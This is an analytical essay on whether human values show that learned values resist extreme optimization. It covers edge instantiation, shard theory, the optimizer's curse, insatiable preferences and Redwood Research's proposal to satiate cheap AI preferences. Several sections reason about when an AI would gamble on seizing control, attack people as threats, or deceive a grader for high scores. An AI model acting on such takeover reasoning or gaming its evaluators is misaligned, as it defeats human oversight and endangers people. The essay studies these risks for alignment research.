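# Do human minds show that learned values resist being pushed to extremes?

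## What extreme instantiation is, and why human behaviour might bear on it

Extreme instantiation happens when a system meets a goal through the highest-scoring outcome it can find, and that outcome is too unusual to resemble what the goal's author meant. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend. Most writers in that field call it edge instantiation. Something similar happens in the legend of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and then finds that he cannot eat.

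Developers train present-day AI systems instead of writing down the systems' goals as formulas, and training produces learned values. These are tendencies to want or choose something, built up by evolution, reinforcement or training without anyone specifying them. Humans are the one well-studied case of capable minds with learned values, so people who disagree about advanced AI keep citing them. Some point to junk food, addiction and ideologues, while others point to the many people who have money or power and seek nothing grotesque with it.

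### The hypothesis

The wiki entry *Edge instantiation*, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, defines the term using a scoring function. Someone has an intuitive outcome X in mind and writes a function F that seems to give X a high score. The maximum of F then tends to lie at an edge of the space of solutions, and looks like a very unnatural version of X or not like X at all.

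Yudkowsky's best-known example began as a reply to the researcher Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile and training that goal on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. If the score counts faces, the highest-scoring plan makes each face as small as physics permits, to fit in more of them. A machine that misread a vague instruction at random would produce varied results, but the search for a top score pushes consistently towards strange ones.

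Hibbard and others objected that a machine that reduces happiness to a count of smileys can hardly be intelligent, as Heylighen (2026) recounts in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on the orthogonality thesis, the view that a system's ability and its aims can vary independently, so that a system might understand perfectly well what people meant and have no tendency to act on it. His case also depends on human values being complicated. If they were simple, someone could write them out in full and the top-scoring outcome would be fine.

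The other standard example is the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the workshop after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. In the simplest version, the broom's score rises with every bucket, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. If the programmer forbids the broom to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build helpers within that limit, and the helpers flood the room. Yudkowsky offers all this as a hypothesis about advanced agents, which search far more options than a person could review, and he expects the problem to be much milder in weaker systems.

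### A hundred hours, three ways of deciding

A small example shows where the push to extremes comes from. A school has 100 hours to divide between exam drill, which raises a test score that managers record, and open discussion, which nobody records. Parents want both. Suppose the year's value to them is the square root of the product of drill hours and discussion hours, which peaks at 50 when the hours are split evenly.

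A maximizer picks the available option with the highest score. If the score counts only drill, it chooses 100 hours of drill and none of discussion, and the year is worth nothing to the parents. The score doesn't penalize discussion, but each hour of it replaces an hour of drill and adds nothing to the score.

A satisficer takes the first option that meets its threshold for good enough, called its aspiration level. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to maximizing, because behaviour is organized around the threshold rather than an optimum. With a threshold of 60 drill hours, every split from 60 to 100 passes, so the threshold allows a moderate choice but doesn't guarantee one. If the school starts from an even split and adds drill an hour at a time, it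 stops at 60 and the year is worth 49. If it considers the all-drill timetable first, it stops there and the year is worth nothing. The same paper also shows that when no option can reach the aspiration level, exploration never settles.

A teacher might instead have no score, only two habits. She adds drill whenever it falls below 55 hours, and she adds discussion whenever discussion falls below 30, because the class gets restless. If she starts with 20 hours of drill, she increases it to 55 and stops. If she starts with 90, she adds discussion until drill is down to 70. Between 55 and 70, neither habit applies, and she doesn't rank one timetable above another. Some writers on AI think of learned values this way, as influences on decisions rather than a quantity to maximise.

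| Decision rule | Drill hours at the end | Worth to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize drill | 100 | 0 |
| Satisfice at 60 | anywhere from 60 to 100 | 49 down to 0 |
| Two habits | 55 to 70 | about 50 down to 46 |

Her moderation depends on the second habit. A teacher who never formed it would keep a 90-hour timetable, and the year would be worth 30.

The maximizer's result holds well beyond this school. In the 2017 talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares quotes a general version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for a world with limited resources. If an agent's score omits an attribute that people care about,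 and its optimization settles, that attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could reduce the attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase something its score counts, and raise its score, so its optimization would not have settled.

Their illustration is a content feed in which people care about four things (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity, and community well-being), and the squares of the four may sum to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and, if the other two fall to zero, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, overall utility rises at first and falls later, so early gains are weak evidence of how the process will end.

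The danger remains even when an agent measures everything that matters. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a restaurant agent that has learned to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but trades one against the other at the wrong rate. It can therefore prefer, above all others, the plan with the most meals and no satisfaction. They also prove that, in a continuous model of the world, a value function can match the human one almost everywhere and still peak at the state humans rate worst. Their construction adds a spike at that state that is too thin for the similarity test to detect.

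These are proofs that bad cases exist. Cross and colleagues call their spiked function not particularly natural, expect the more natural near-matches to be well aligned, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce a bad one. This gap is part of why human evidence is attractive, since there are many people and one can at least try to count how often their values become extreme.

### Why a threshold does not settle the matter

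Whether a system with an aspiration level stops once it has enough depends on how the rest of the system uses that threshold. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents Simon's aspiration level as a function worth 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Under uncertainty, the expected value of that function is the probability of passing the threshold, so an agent that maximizes its expected score maximizes that probability.

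At the school, some planned hours might fall through because teachers fall ill. Planning 75 hours of drill gives a 99.9% chance of delivering at least 60, and planning 100 gives 99.99%. The agent therefore plans 100 hours of drill and no discussion, as the plain maximizer did. The broom behaves the same way if its goal gives full marks for a full cauldron and nothing extra for more water. It keeps fetching pails, as Soares puts it, on the off chance that the cauldron has a leak.

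Another fix is to have the agent accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, but flooding the room also meets that threshold. Some other part of the system has to propose the plans, and if that part maximizes anything (Yudkowsky's example is a routine that tries to save disk space), the plan it ranks highest may be an odd one that still meets the threshold. Building a maximizer to do the job might also count as a good enough plan. Yudkowsky argues for these possibilities but does not demonstrate them in a working system. They still affect what to look for in people, because someone who says "that's enough" about income may push without limit on safety or certainty.

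### What shaped human values

Three processes built the values that people have, and the two camps disagree about which of them resembles the training of an AI system.

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how natural selection, which works on genes over generations, could produce wants without foresight. An animal brain cannot work out that fat eaten now will carry a child through the winter, so the lineages that survived were those in which fat tasted good. When human ancestors became able to reason about almost anything, they reasoned about how to get what already felt rewarding. Selection for reproduction alone thus left behind what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for sugar, status and music, and love of one's children. Heylighen makes a related argument using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of vicarious selectors, which are internal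 checks that stand in for selection itself. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Such checks accumulated over time, each acting on its own part of the problem, and in Heylighen's account the organism never adds them into a single number.

Reinforcement makes rewarded actions more likely during a person's life, and over the years the person forms attachments that genes could not specify, such as to a particular spouse or football club. Culture passes learning from one generation to the next. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information to the next. Humans also have speech, teaching and writing, which pass on rules about how much is too much.

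On the worrying account, AI training corresponds to natural selection. Selection was as strict as possible about one simple target, genetic fitness, yet Soares stresses that it produced minds with innumerable other goals. Those goals tracked fitness in the ancestral environment but stopped tracking it when people invented birth control. By the same logic, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score, should yield goals that fit the training environment but diverge once the model has more options. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues by analogy to human evolution. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, a powerful AI might best satisfy its preferences with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

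Their opponents compare training to the learning that happens within a lifetime. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes describes the comparison he opposes, in which an outer algorithm (a learning procedure, or natural selection) edits an inner algorithm that acts (a trained Pac-Man player, or a brain). The critics reply that genes specify a learner, as engineers specify a network and a reward signal, and that the learner then forms values through experience. On this view, natural selection corresponds to the AI research field trying out one design after another.

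| Process | Counterpart in AI, on the worrying account | Counterpart in AI, on the reassuring account |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training by gradient descent | Researchers choosing designs and reward signals |
| Reinforcement within a life | Learning that a finished system does later | Training by gradient descent |
| Culture | Little weight | Human-written text that a model learns from |

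The mapping of culture is the loosest. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with the text they learn to predict, which would make culture part of training. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the economist Robin Hanson suspects that they consider culture minor compared with DNA.

Within-life learning is the better match for gradient descent in one respect, since gradient descent changes the network that will act, while selection changes only the genetic instructions for building a brain. The choice between them affects what counts as evidence. Contraception is a central case if selection is the right counterpart, whereas if within-life learning is, the relevant cases are people whose particular attachments did or did not become extreme.

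### The two readings

The strongest case for the reassuring reading starts with the fact that, of billions of people, very few have devoted everything to one measurable thing, even though human minds can plan far ahead and were shaped by crude reward signals that nobody designed to produce decency or balance. Laziness cannot be the whole explanation, because most people would refuse the maximum even if it were handed to them. They would not trade their friends and children for a lifetime of the most intense sweetness available. Learned values act as many partial checks, and a person uses all of them to judge any new option, including becoming more extreme. On this view, extreme instantiation requires a single score and a search guided by nothing else, and learning does not normally produce that combination.

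The worrying reading explains the same observations by circumstance. If something grotesque would satisfy a drive best, the drive still looks ordinary as long as that option is missing. A taste for sweetness led people to ripe fruit when ripe fruit was the sweetest thing around. Yudkowsky calls this the context change problem. An agent that has learned to value smiles will make people happy while that is the only way it can produce smiles, and everyone will conclude that it works as intended. Human circumstances have already changed in this way, and each time behaviour moved away from whatever had shaped the drive. People have also never been able to search very well through their options, or to rebuild their surroundings or their own brains at will. If a mind with human-like drives had those abilities, the moderation that looked like part of its character would disappear along with the limits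 that caused it.

The dispute, then, is over whether people are moderate because of their values or because of their situation. More examples of moderate people in ordinary situations will not settle it, since both views predict them. The standard examples are also disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody could easily have predicted the human taste for ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Falk Lieder, commenting on a forum copy of Hanson's post in January 2026, thought it was predictable. If he is right, people's wants moved off target in a direction an informed observer could have anticipated, and perhaps guarded against.

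### Four questions for every body of evidence

Evidence on human values ranges from laboratory experiments to biographies, and it bears on the quarrel unevenly. Four questions help to weigh it.

The weight of evidence about a human drive depends on whether the drive was learned, and by which process. A newborn's liking for sweetness comes from natural selection, while an adult's devotion to a political cause comes from reinforcement and culture. Evidence about evolved drives matters most if the worrying account of training is right, and evidence about learned ones matters most if the reassuring account is right.

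Human restraint is evidence about learned values only if extreme options were available. A medieval peasant who never gorged on refined sugar shows nothing about restraint, because he had little or no sugar to gorge on. Law, custom and the opinion of neighbours also take options away from people who might otherwise use them. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that modern AI systems remain unconstrained by such norms and institutions. Restraint that people show because of these pressures may therefore not carry over to AI.

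People may not think of the extreme options open to them. Someone who suddenly becomes rich might be able to afford some very strange ways of satisfying an old want and never think of one. People usually choose among a few familiar ideas, whereas the best of a billion options may be unlike anything anyone has seen. Evidence from ingenious, obsessive or well-advised people is therefore more useful here than evidence from the average shopper.

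Whether a result is extreme depends on whose standard is used. A couple who use contraception and raise no children may have a good marriage by their own values, even though they are a bizarre outcome of an evolved drive when measured by the reproduction that natural selection rewarded. Yudkowsky himself thinks it is good that evolution's single goal splintered, and adds that he is a human saying so. A zealot may likewise judge his own life a success while everyone around him is appalled. On the worrying account of training, people are in the position of natural selection in the contraception case, because they supply the pressure that produces another mind, and it would be no comfort to them if that mind were satisfied with the result.

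## The argument that human values show learned values can be safe

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope used human values as evidence about what learning can produce. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre in Berkeley, and Pope was a doctoral student in Oregon. Their argument has four steps:

1. People are general intelligences. They plan, invent things and solve problems that nobody prepared them for.
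2. People learn most of what they value during their lives, from fairly crude rewards.
3. Many people care, often for decades, about real things outside their own heads, including beings much weaker than themselves.
4. Some learning process therefore gives capable minds values of this sort, and researchers can study how it works.

The argument is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to a case. Turner imagines an alien who says its people solved the alignment problem long ago by training "protein computers" on crude reward signals. The alien has forgotten the details but leaves behind a few billion of these machines, which are people. Any sensible researcher would start by examining them. Alignment theorists had meanwhile been working out how to specify an idealized program that fills the universe with diamond. Turner objected that many people already care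 about diamonds, and something must have caused them to.

The argument does not depend on inferring that a more capable AI will turn out well because people did. One defender points out that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamics of wings also applies to aircraft that can. Some critics reply that researchers have looked at the human mechanisms and judged that they would not scale, for instance because they depend on people having roughly equal power. Turner and Pope think nobody can judge that without a step-by-step account of how human values form. They are right, but since no such account exists yet, nobody can conclude that the mechanisms would scale either.

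The claim that people learn their values rests on a limit to what genes can encode. A person's concept of death forms during childhood, at a location in the brain that no gene could specify in advance. Genes can therefore build a circuit that responds to sugar, but not one that detects thoughts of death and rewards or punishes them. Critics object that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner answers that mathematical ability is heritable too, and that genes presumably influence it by tuning how the brain learns or how its neurons are first connected. This answer preserves the claim that values are learned but weakens the comparison with AI, because inherited tuning may be part of what makes people kind, and an AI system would not inherit it.

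### Values that steer the search

Filan (2023) introduced a podcast interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless optimizer or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Pope and Turner believe people are such a mishmash. In their account, called shard theory, a shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates how a shard forms. A friend's smile activates a person's reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, and the person becomes inclined towards friendship. *shard theory is it true for humans*, a later review, repeats the theory's example of a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, then to model where it might be.

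Turner's favourite example is a person who values candy. She might have a few thousand small rules in her head, learned from tens of thousands of rewarding events. One rule makes her reach for candy when she sees it. Another makes getting candy a goal when she is hungry, her blood sugar is low and candy is available. Another makes her salivate at the word. If she lost the salivation rule, she would still value candy in the ordinary sense.

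These rules don't assign a number to each possible future, so Turner thinks it is a mistake to ask what would maximize her candy value. Someone who searched for whatever activated the rules most strongly would probably find a bizarre stimulus, which might not get her any candy. The proofs that the highest-scoring outcome can be disastrous when the score is slightly wrong assume that something is searching for that outcome. On Turner's account, a person's values determine what they choose, and nothing inside the person is searching for ways to activate those values.

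Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son is wasting his time at school. In one version, she makes the boy care about doing what she would grade as hard work. The top-scoring plan might then be one that deceives her, and he can find more such plans as he gets cleverer. She is safe only if her judgement holds up against every plan he can think of. Turner calls this grader optimization, meaning that the system plans in order to get a high grade from some evaluator, which could be a person, a program or the boy's own mental model of his mother.

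In the other version she makes him care about working hard. On his first day he meets friends who are talking about the video game Fortnite. He foresees that if he stays, he will daydream about games in maths class and learn less, so he asks one of them about the third homework problem and starts walking away. He does not need a flawless definition of hard work, because he isn't trying to score well by that definition.

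A person can grade plans without being a grader optimizer. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is grading plans. He would be a grader optimizer if his only aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

### The optimizer's curse

Every estimate contains some error. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is usually worse than it looked, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it grows with the number of options.

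Suppose every plan is worth 10, and the estimates follow a bell curve around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of five plans will seem to be worth about 11.2, the best of a thousand 13.2, and the best of a million 14.9. Errors of that kind do limited harm. The serious danger is a plan that defeats the evaluation, such as one that manipulates whoever is judging it. If one plan in 10,000 is a ruinous trap that looks better than every other plan, a planner who considers five plans will meet a trap about once in 2,000 decisions, while one who considers 100,000 will almost always meet one and choose it. Discounting high estimates helps only if the planner knows how its errors are distributed, and a wide search tends to turn up plans whose errors the planner has misjudged.

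Turner thinks ordinary planning is at the mild end. If he compares three research directions and happens to be grumpy while considering one, he may wrongly drop it, but he does not expect the mistake to be fatal. He also thinks that a mind that can reflect on its own thinking will avoid traps, because it can predict that looking for them would work against what it cares about. He compares this to a man who is considerate everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself, he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the trait.

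The most serious reply is that strong selection may return inside the planner. A useful plan is far better than a random one, so some process must have picked it out. If a person or machine compares only five plans, but the part that proposes them has already discarded 20,000 drafts for each, the five were selected from about 100,000 drafts. The traps then return if they also score well by the standard the proposing part uses. A satisficer has the same problem when a maximizing routine supplies its options.

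Turner's rough code for a diamond-making planner shows how easily the number of candidate plans can grow. The program samples five changes to its current plan, adopts the first that is expected to produce more diamonds, and repeats until none of the sampled changes helps. A thousand rounds could involve up to 5,000 candidates. Turner says the code leaves a lot out. Among other things, it omits the reflection that is supposed to keep the search away from traps.

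He expects reflection to keep working as an agent becomes more capable, since an agent that cares about diamonds does not want to become so "smart" that it deludes itself. One critic doubts this even for humans, and suspects that if people could edit their own brains, several would be too careless to avoid destroying themselves. Neither has evidence, since nobody has yet had that ability. Human experience supports the narrower claim that a mind can plan usefully without ranking every plan it could conceive of, but it is weak evidence about minds that search far more widely.

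### Who decides what counts as being fooled

Reflection protects an agent's values as the agent understands them. Suppose a developer wants diamonds and rewards a system whenever it produces pretty, transparent rocks. At first those rocks are diamonds, but once the system becomes powerful, it covers the planet in clear quartz. The developer considers this a disastrous exploit, but the system would not change course after reflecting, because the quartz is an excellent way to get what it wants.

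The mother has a similar problem. Her son might come to value challenging work, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. He sincerely cares about something close to what she intended, and his values give him no reason to stop.

Turner accepts that a superintelligent system with the wrong values would be fatal. He replies that people have confused two questions: how a mind with good values should plan, and how to get good values into it. He claims to have answered only the first, and says that grader optimization adds a danger that would exist even if everything else went well. His critics think developers have to solve both problems, and that a grader good enough to train the right values might also be good enough to withstand a system that tries to get high scores from it.

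The disagreement matters less if small errors in values are harmless. Turner considers two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink stones and one who prefers white, and expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. That seems right, but the quartz-maker's values also differ from its developer's in what looked like a detail. An error's harm depends on whether it affects something people care about, which the structure of the agent's planning does not determine. Shard theory therefore gives a reason to expect fewer grotesque outcomes from search, but much less reason to expect that the agent will learn the intended values.

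### How much anyone knows about the human mechanism

Turner has admitted that he could explain only parts of how kindness develops. Some of his account resembles established neuroscience. In the brain of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, separate regions each promote a behaviour such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid control the muscles. Turner and Pope similarly describe shards as bidding for plans, although a fish's choice between fleeing and feeding is very different from a person's devotion to a friend.

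Critics from neighbouring fields said that most of shard theory's true claims were already known under other names, and that its new claims were confused. The theory is also hard to test directly, because a person's shards depend on a lifetime of rewards. Turner thought the best way to refute it would be to attack its assumptions, for example by showing that brains do not learn by reinforcement, or that evolution built most human motives as specialized modules.

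Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describes two ways people acquire values. In conditioned reinforcement, people come to value what has accompanied reward, which pushes their values to change when society changes. Imitating other people preserves the old values and keeps the change from being too abrupt. This is a theoretical framework, not an experiment, but if it is right, some of the stability in human values comes from copying others, and someone who learned from reward alone would lack that source of stability.

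Pope remained confident. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* he said that human value formation is not that complex, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%. Turner moved away from the theory. He later said he had burned out before getting past introductory material, felt he was failing to convey his intuitions, and had come to think it was more important to check whether real systems develop several situational shards at all. He has since cited a network trained to solve mazes as evidence that they do. That result comes from a small artificial network, so it supports the idea that training can produce shards but does not show whether shards explain human kindness.

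### The circularity objection

*Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* makes a much bolder claim than Turner did. It calls the values that the brain's innate reward system gives people "ridiculously reliable", since almost everyone ends up with empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. It also treats modern obesity as a surprisingly mild failure. The author later stopped endorsing that version of the post, but its reasoning is common and drew an objection that applies to much casual talk about human values.

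The objection is that we infer the reward system's target from how people behave, and we judge what it achieved from the same behavior. The target and the result are therefore bound to match, so the match gives us no evidence about whether training hits its targets.

The critic who raised this objection went through the possible findings. Empathy is common and people approve of it, so it counts as a success. Psychopathy is rare and people deplore it, so its rarity counts as a success with a few exceptions. Boundless compassion is admirable but rare, and nobody counts that as a failure because nobody expected most people to have it. Selfishness is common and unattractive, so people call it part of human nature. The only remaining possibility would be behaviour that is common and horrifies the people who engage in it, but a society like that would either collapse or come to regard the behaviour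 as normal.

Another critic similarly argues that a survey taken before contraception was invented would have found people divided over whether they truly valued sex without children. In this critic's view, people today look back at whatever survived the change and call that the true value.

This objection defeats the claim that human learning turned out correctly, unless someone can name a target for that learning that isn't inferred from its results. Turner's existence proof holds up better, because adults could have wanted only to stimulate their own reward circuits, and an observer could easily tell that world from ours. So it is a real finding that learning can make a mind care about things outside itself. But calling the resulting values safe requires a standard, and the people applying that standard got it from the same learning process.

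Defenders reply that they rely on a mechanism as well as on behaviour. They argue that weak genetic tendencies, a reward system and an efficient learning rule combine to install particular values. This claim is testable, because it would be wrong if brain research showed that the combination didn't work, but it still leaves open which values the process was supposed to install.

Better evidence would need a standard set before anyone saw the outcome. Parents could record what they are trying to teach their children, and researchers could compare that with how the children behave as adults. Before gaining money or office, people could write down which changes in themselves they would count as corruption. A scientist who knew only the brain's reward circuits could try to predict which values people will form. Defenders imagine an anthropologist doing this 100,000 years ago and correctly predicting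 empathy within the group, parental instinct and revenge, but nobody made that prediction in advance.

The critic who pressed the objection also named measurements that could have come out differently, including how much people vary, how much they change in unusual situations, and how much their decency depends on outside enforcement. The most informative observations would be of people who can do as they like without lasting consequences, but such situations rarely leave records, and the people who arrange them for themselves are unlikely to be typical.

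### Ten bits of kindness

One of the argument's defenders argued that the variation among people is a reason for optimism. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes about ten bits, far less selection than AI training applies. If ten bits are enough to get from an average person to an unusually kind one, he reasoned, then whatever produces kindness in people must be able to produce more of it. If it were already at its limit, people would hardly differ in how kind they are.

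The variation does show that the average person is below the ceiling for kindness, but it doesn't show how far that ceiling is above the kindest people. The tallest man in a thousand is roughly 20 centimetres above average, but it doesn't follow that the causes of height could produce a healthy man of four metres. Extra selection also has diminishing returns. If caring followed a bell curve, the most caring of a thousand people would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Choosing from a million people, which doubles the selection to 20 bits, would raise that only to about 4.9. The defender's plan is to understand what produces kindness and strengthen it directly. That might go further than selection, but the ten bits don't show how much further.

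Selecting people by how caring they appear also runs into the optimizer's curse. The safety of a powerful system depends on how it behaves when nobody can check it, but the available evidence is mostly about how people behave when others can check them. If kindness in these two situations had a correlation of 0.5, someone who looked 3.2 standard deviations kinder than average would on average be only 1.6 standard deviations kinder when unchecked. Under the same bell curve, the thousand candidates would also include someone about as far below average as the winner is above it.

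## The argument that people look moderate only because their options are few

In the online material to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who say they want nothing extreme have seldom had an easy way to get something extreme. On the page *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they describe a thought experiment they have sometimes put to people who claimed to have no vast ambitions. The person finds a lamp with a friendly genie in it. The genie reliably grants what the person actually wants, and truthfully lists the unforeseen side effects of each wish, starting with the ones the person would care about most. Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether anyone could talk the person into considering wiping out malaria.

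The genie removes most of the ordinary reasons for leaving the world alone, such as effort and the fear of making things worse. Someone who accepts its offer already wanted large changes but lacked the means to make them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that intelligence and wealth have a similar but smaller effect, because they let a person achieve more with the same effort. They don't report what people answered, but few seem likely to refuse.

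Ending malaria, however, is ambitious without being grotesque. The result is what the wisher meant, and the list of side effects lets the wisher reject a version that conflicts with their other values. The wish would also exterminate the parasites that cause malaria, but hardly anyone would object to that. So the question gives good reason to think that people would change the world on a vast scale if they could, but much less reason to think that the changes would be extreme instantiations of their values.

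### Adding an endless want to a satiable one

A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe, she stops worrying about oxygen and doesn't start stockpiling canisters. *Can the AI be satisfied*, another page of the same material, contrasts her want for oxygen with wants that are never fully satisfied, such as the wish to make the world better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if someone has both kinds of want, their wants as a whole can't be satisfied.

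In symbols, let *a* be the air a person has, measured so that 1 is as much as she can use, and let *r* be the resources left for everything else. Her total value is

min(*a*, 1) + *v*(*r*).

The first term rises until *a* reaches 1 and then stays constant. The second term, *v*, can be any function that keeps rising. Once she has enough air, going from *r* to a larger amount *r′* changes her total by *v*(*r′*) − *v*(*r*), which is positive, so she always prefers more. Twenty other satisfied wants would add a constant to her total, and she would still prefer more.

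Some endless wants don't look like greed, such as the wish for certainty that kept the broom fetching pails, or a wish to protect something for ever. A system that wants only to paint one particular car red can go on building defences against anyone who might paint it blue. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the more complicated a system's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will never be fully satisfied. If each want independently had a 5% chance of being endless, a mind with twenty wants would have a 64% chance of containing at least one endless want. On this argument, complexity makes a mind less safe, whereas Turner and Pope argue that a person's many separate values keep any one of them in check.

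### How much an agent would risk for more

The algebra is right, but it shows only the direction of a preference, not its strength. What an agent will risk depends on that strength.

Suppose *v*(*r*) = *r*/(1 + *r*). This function always rises but never reaches 1, so the total never reaches 2. An agent with enough air and *r* = 1,000 has a total of about 1.999. It is offered a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, the agent gets unlimited resources, for a total of 2. If it fails, the agent loses everything, including its air, for a total of 0. The agent could gain only about 0.001 and could lose nearly 2, so a 0.05% chance of failure is enough to make it refuse.

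| Resources *r* | Total value | Highest risk of losing everything it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.909 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.999 | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.999999 | 0.00005% |

A second agent's *v* is *r*/1,000, which rises without limit. With *r* = 1,000, its total is 2. It would accept a gamble that could raise *r* to a million, for a total of 1,001, even if the chance of ruin were 99.8%. Both agents prefer every larger amount to every smaller one, so both are insatiable according to the sum argument, but only the second is reckless. A person who won't stake her home on a fair bet looks more like the first agent, although someone whose value kept rising without limit, but more and more slowly, might also refuse.

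The desire for certainty is bounded because the probability that the car is red can't exceed 1. An agent that is already 99.9% sure can gain at most another 0.1 percentage points of certainty, so it should not take a 1% risk of losing the car to get it.

This caution depends on the risk of something going wrong. At *r* = 1,000, the bounded agent turns down a takeover that has a one in 1,000 chance of ruining it, but goes ahead when the chance is one in 10,000. A sufficiently capable AI might face risks that small. If so, it would take everything for an improvement worth a two-thousandth of what it already had.

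Even a weak scruple could still stop the bounded agent, because the gain is only about 0.001 and any dislike of the method that outweighs it is enough. This may describe many comfortable people, who could profit from cheating a neighbour but don't, partly because they need the money so little. The agent with unlimited wants would override any scruple of fixed weight once the prize was large enough. To stop even the bounded agent, the scruple must apply to every way of getting the resources, and a more capable agent will find more ways.

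Fear can lead the agent to attack its neighbours when the desire for more resources would not. If it believes that neighbours left alone have a 1% chance of destroying it, it will accept a risk of up to about 1.05% to remove them and take their resources. That is roughly twenty times the risk it would accept for the resources alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to see people as this kind of threat, because people could build a rival to it.

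### Satisfying the cheap wants

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers satisfy a system's unwanted preferences when these are bounded and easy to satisfy. For example, if a system wants a high score from a grader, developers can give it one with almost no effort. The proposal applies only if the system hasn't been caught behaving dangerously and satisfying the preferences doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious.

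The proposal rests on an analogy with hunger, which is not a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies make sure their members can eat without doing either. But while a hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls all the food, it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when someone has spilled a bag of food nearby. The AI work that matters most for safety is hard for people to check, so developers are in the position of a trainer who can't see the dog.

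In practice, developers would make the system real offers until they found a cheap payment that it valued as much as a 99% chance of getting the cheap thing it wanted most. They would then make that payment on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. If the system's unintended wants were all cheap to satisfy, it would have no reason to seize control unless it put its chance of success above 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. That threshold would be about 89% if it were 90% confident in them, and just under 50% if it were 50% confident. The scheme therefore depends heavily on developers keeping their promises and being able to show that they do.

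Redwood Research acknowledges limits to this approach. The payments satisfy the min(*a*, 1) part of a system's values but leave *v*(*r*) untouched. If a system's motivation is nine parts easily satisfied desires and one part hidden ambition for power, satisfying the nine parts means the ambition determines what the system does next, restrained mainly by the prospect of losing the payments if caught. Governments have a similar problem when they feed people who fundamentally oppose them, since people who aren't struggling for food have more time to organise a rebellion. A system might also overestimate its chances of taking over, and a vastly superhuman one might correctly judge that its chances are good.

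Finding out what an AI system wants is also difficult. When the proposal's author offered Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a deal of this kind, it mostly answered that it had no preferences of its own. A satisfied system might also try less hard. Developers could train it to try hard again, but that training might leave it needing larger payments or caring less about losing them. The proposal compares this problem to hedonic adaptation, in which satisfaction returns towards its earlier level.

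### The lazy person's servant

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system that doesn't try hard may not stay that way. They ask what happens when a person who hates work gets a reasonable chance to create a servant that works much harder and will do everything for him from then on. If his chores take ten hours a week and building the servant takes forty hours, he recovers the time in four weeks, so the more he hates work, the more he wants to build it. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter page on the same theme, adds that a lazy system might even remove its own laziness if that took little effort. Satisficing, or settling for a good enough plan, is in their phrase not "a stable equilibrium", because building a maximizer can itself be a good enough plan.

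How far ahead the lazy person looks matters a great deal, since someone who cares only about avoiding effort this week won't start a forty-hour project. The servant's character matters too. Householders hire gardeners who work harder than they do, and they usually just get a tidy garden, because the job is limited to the garden and the gardener has other interests and obeys the law. A lazy person also dislikes trouble, which is a reason to avoid a servant that might flood the house. But checking the servant's design takes effort, so a lazy person tends to skip it.

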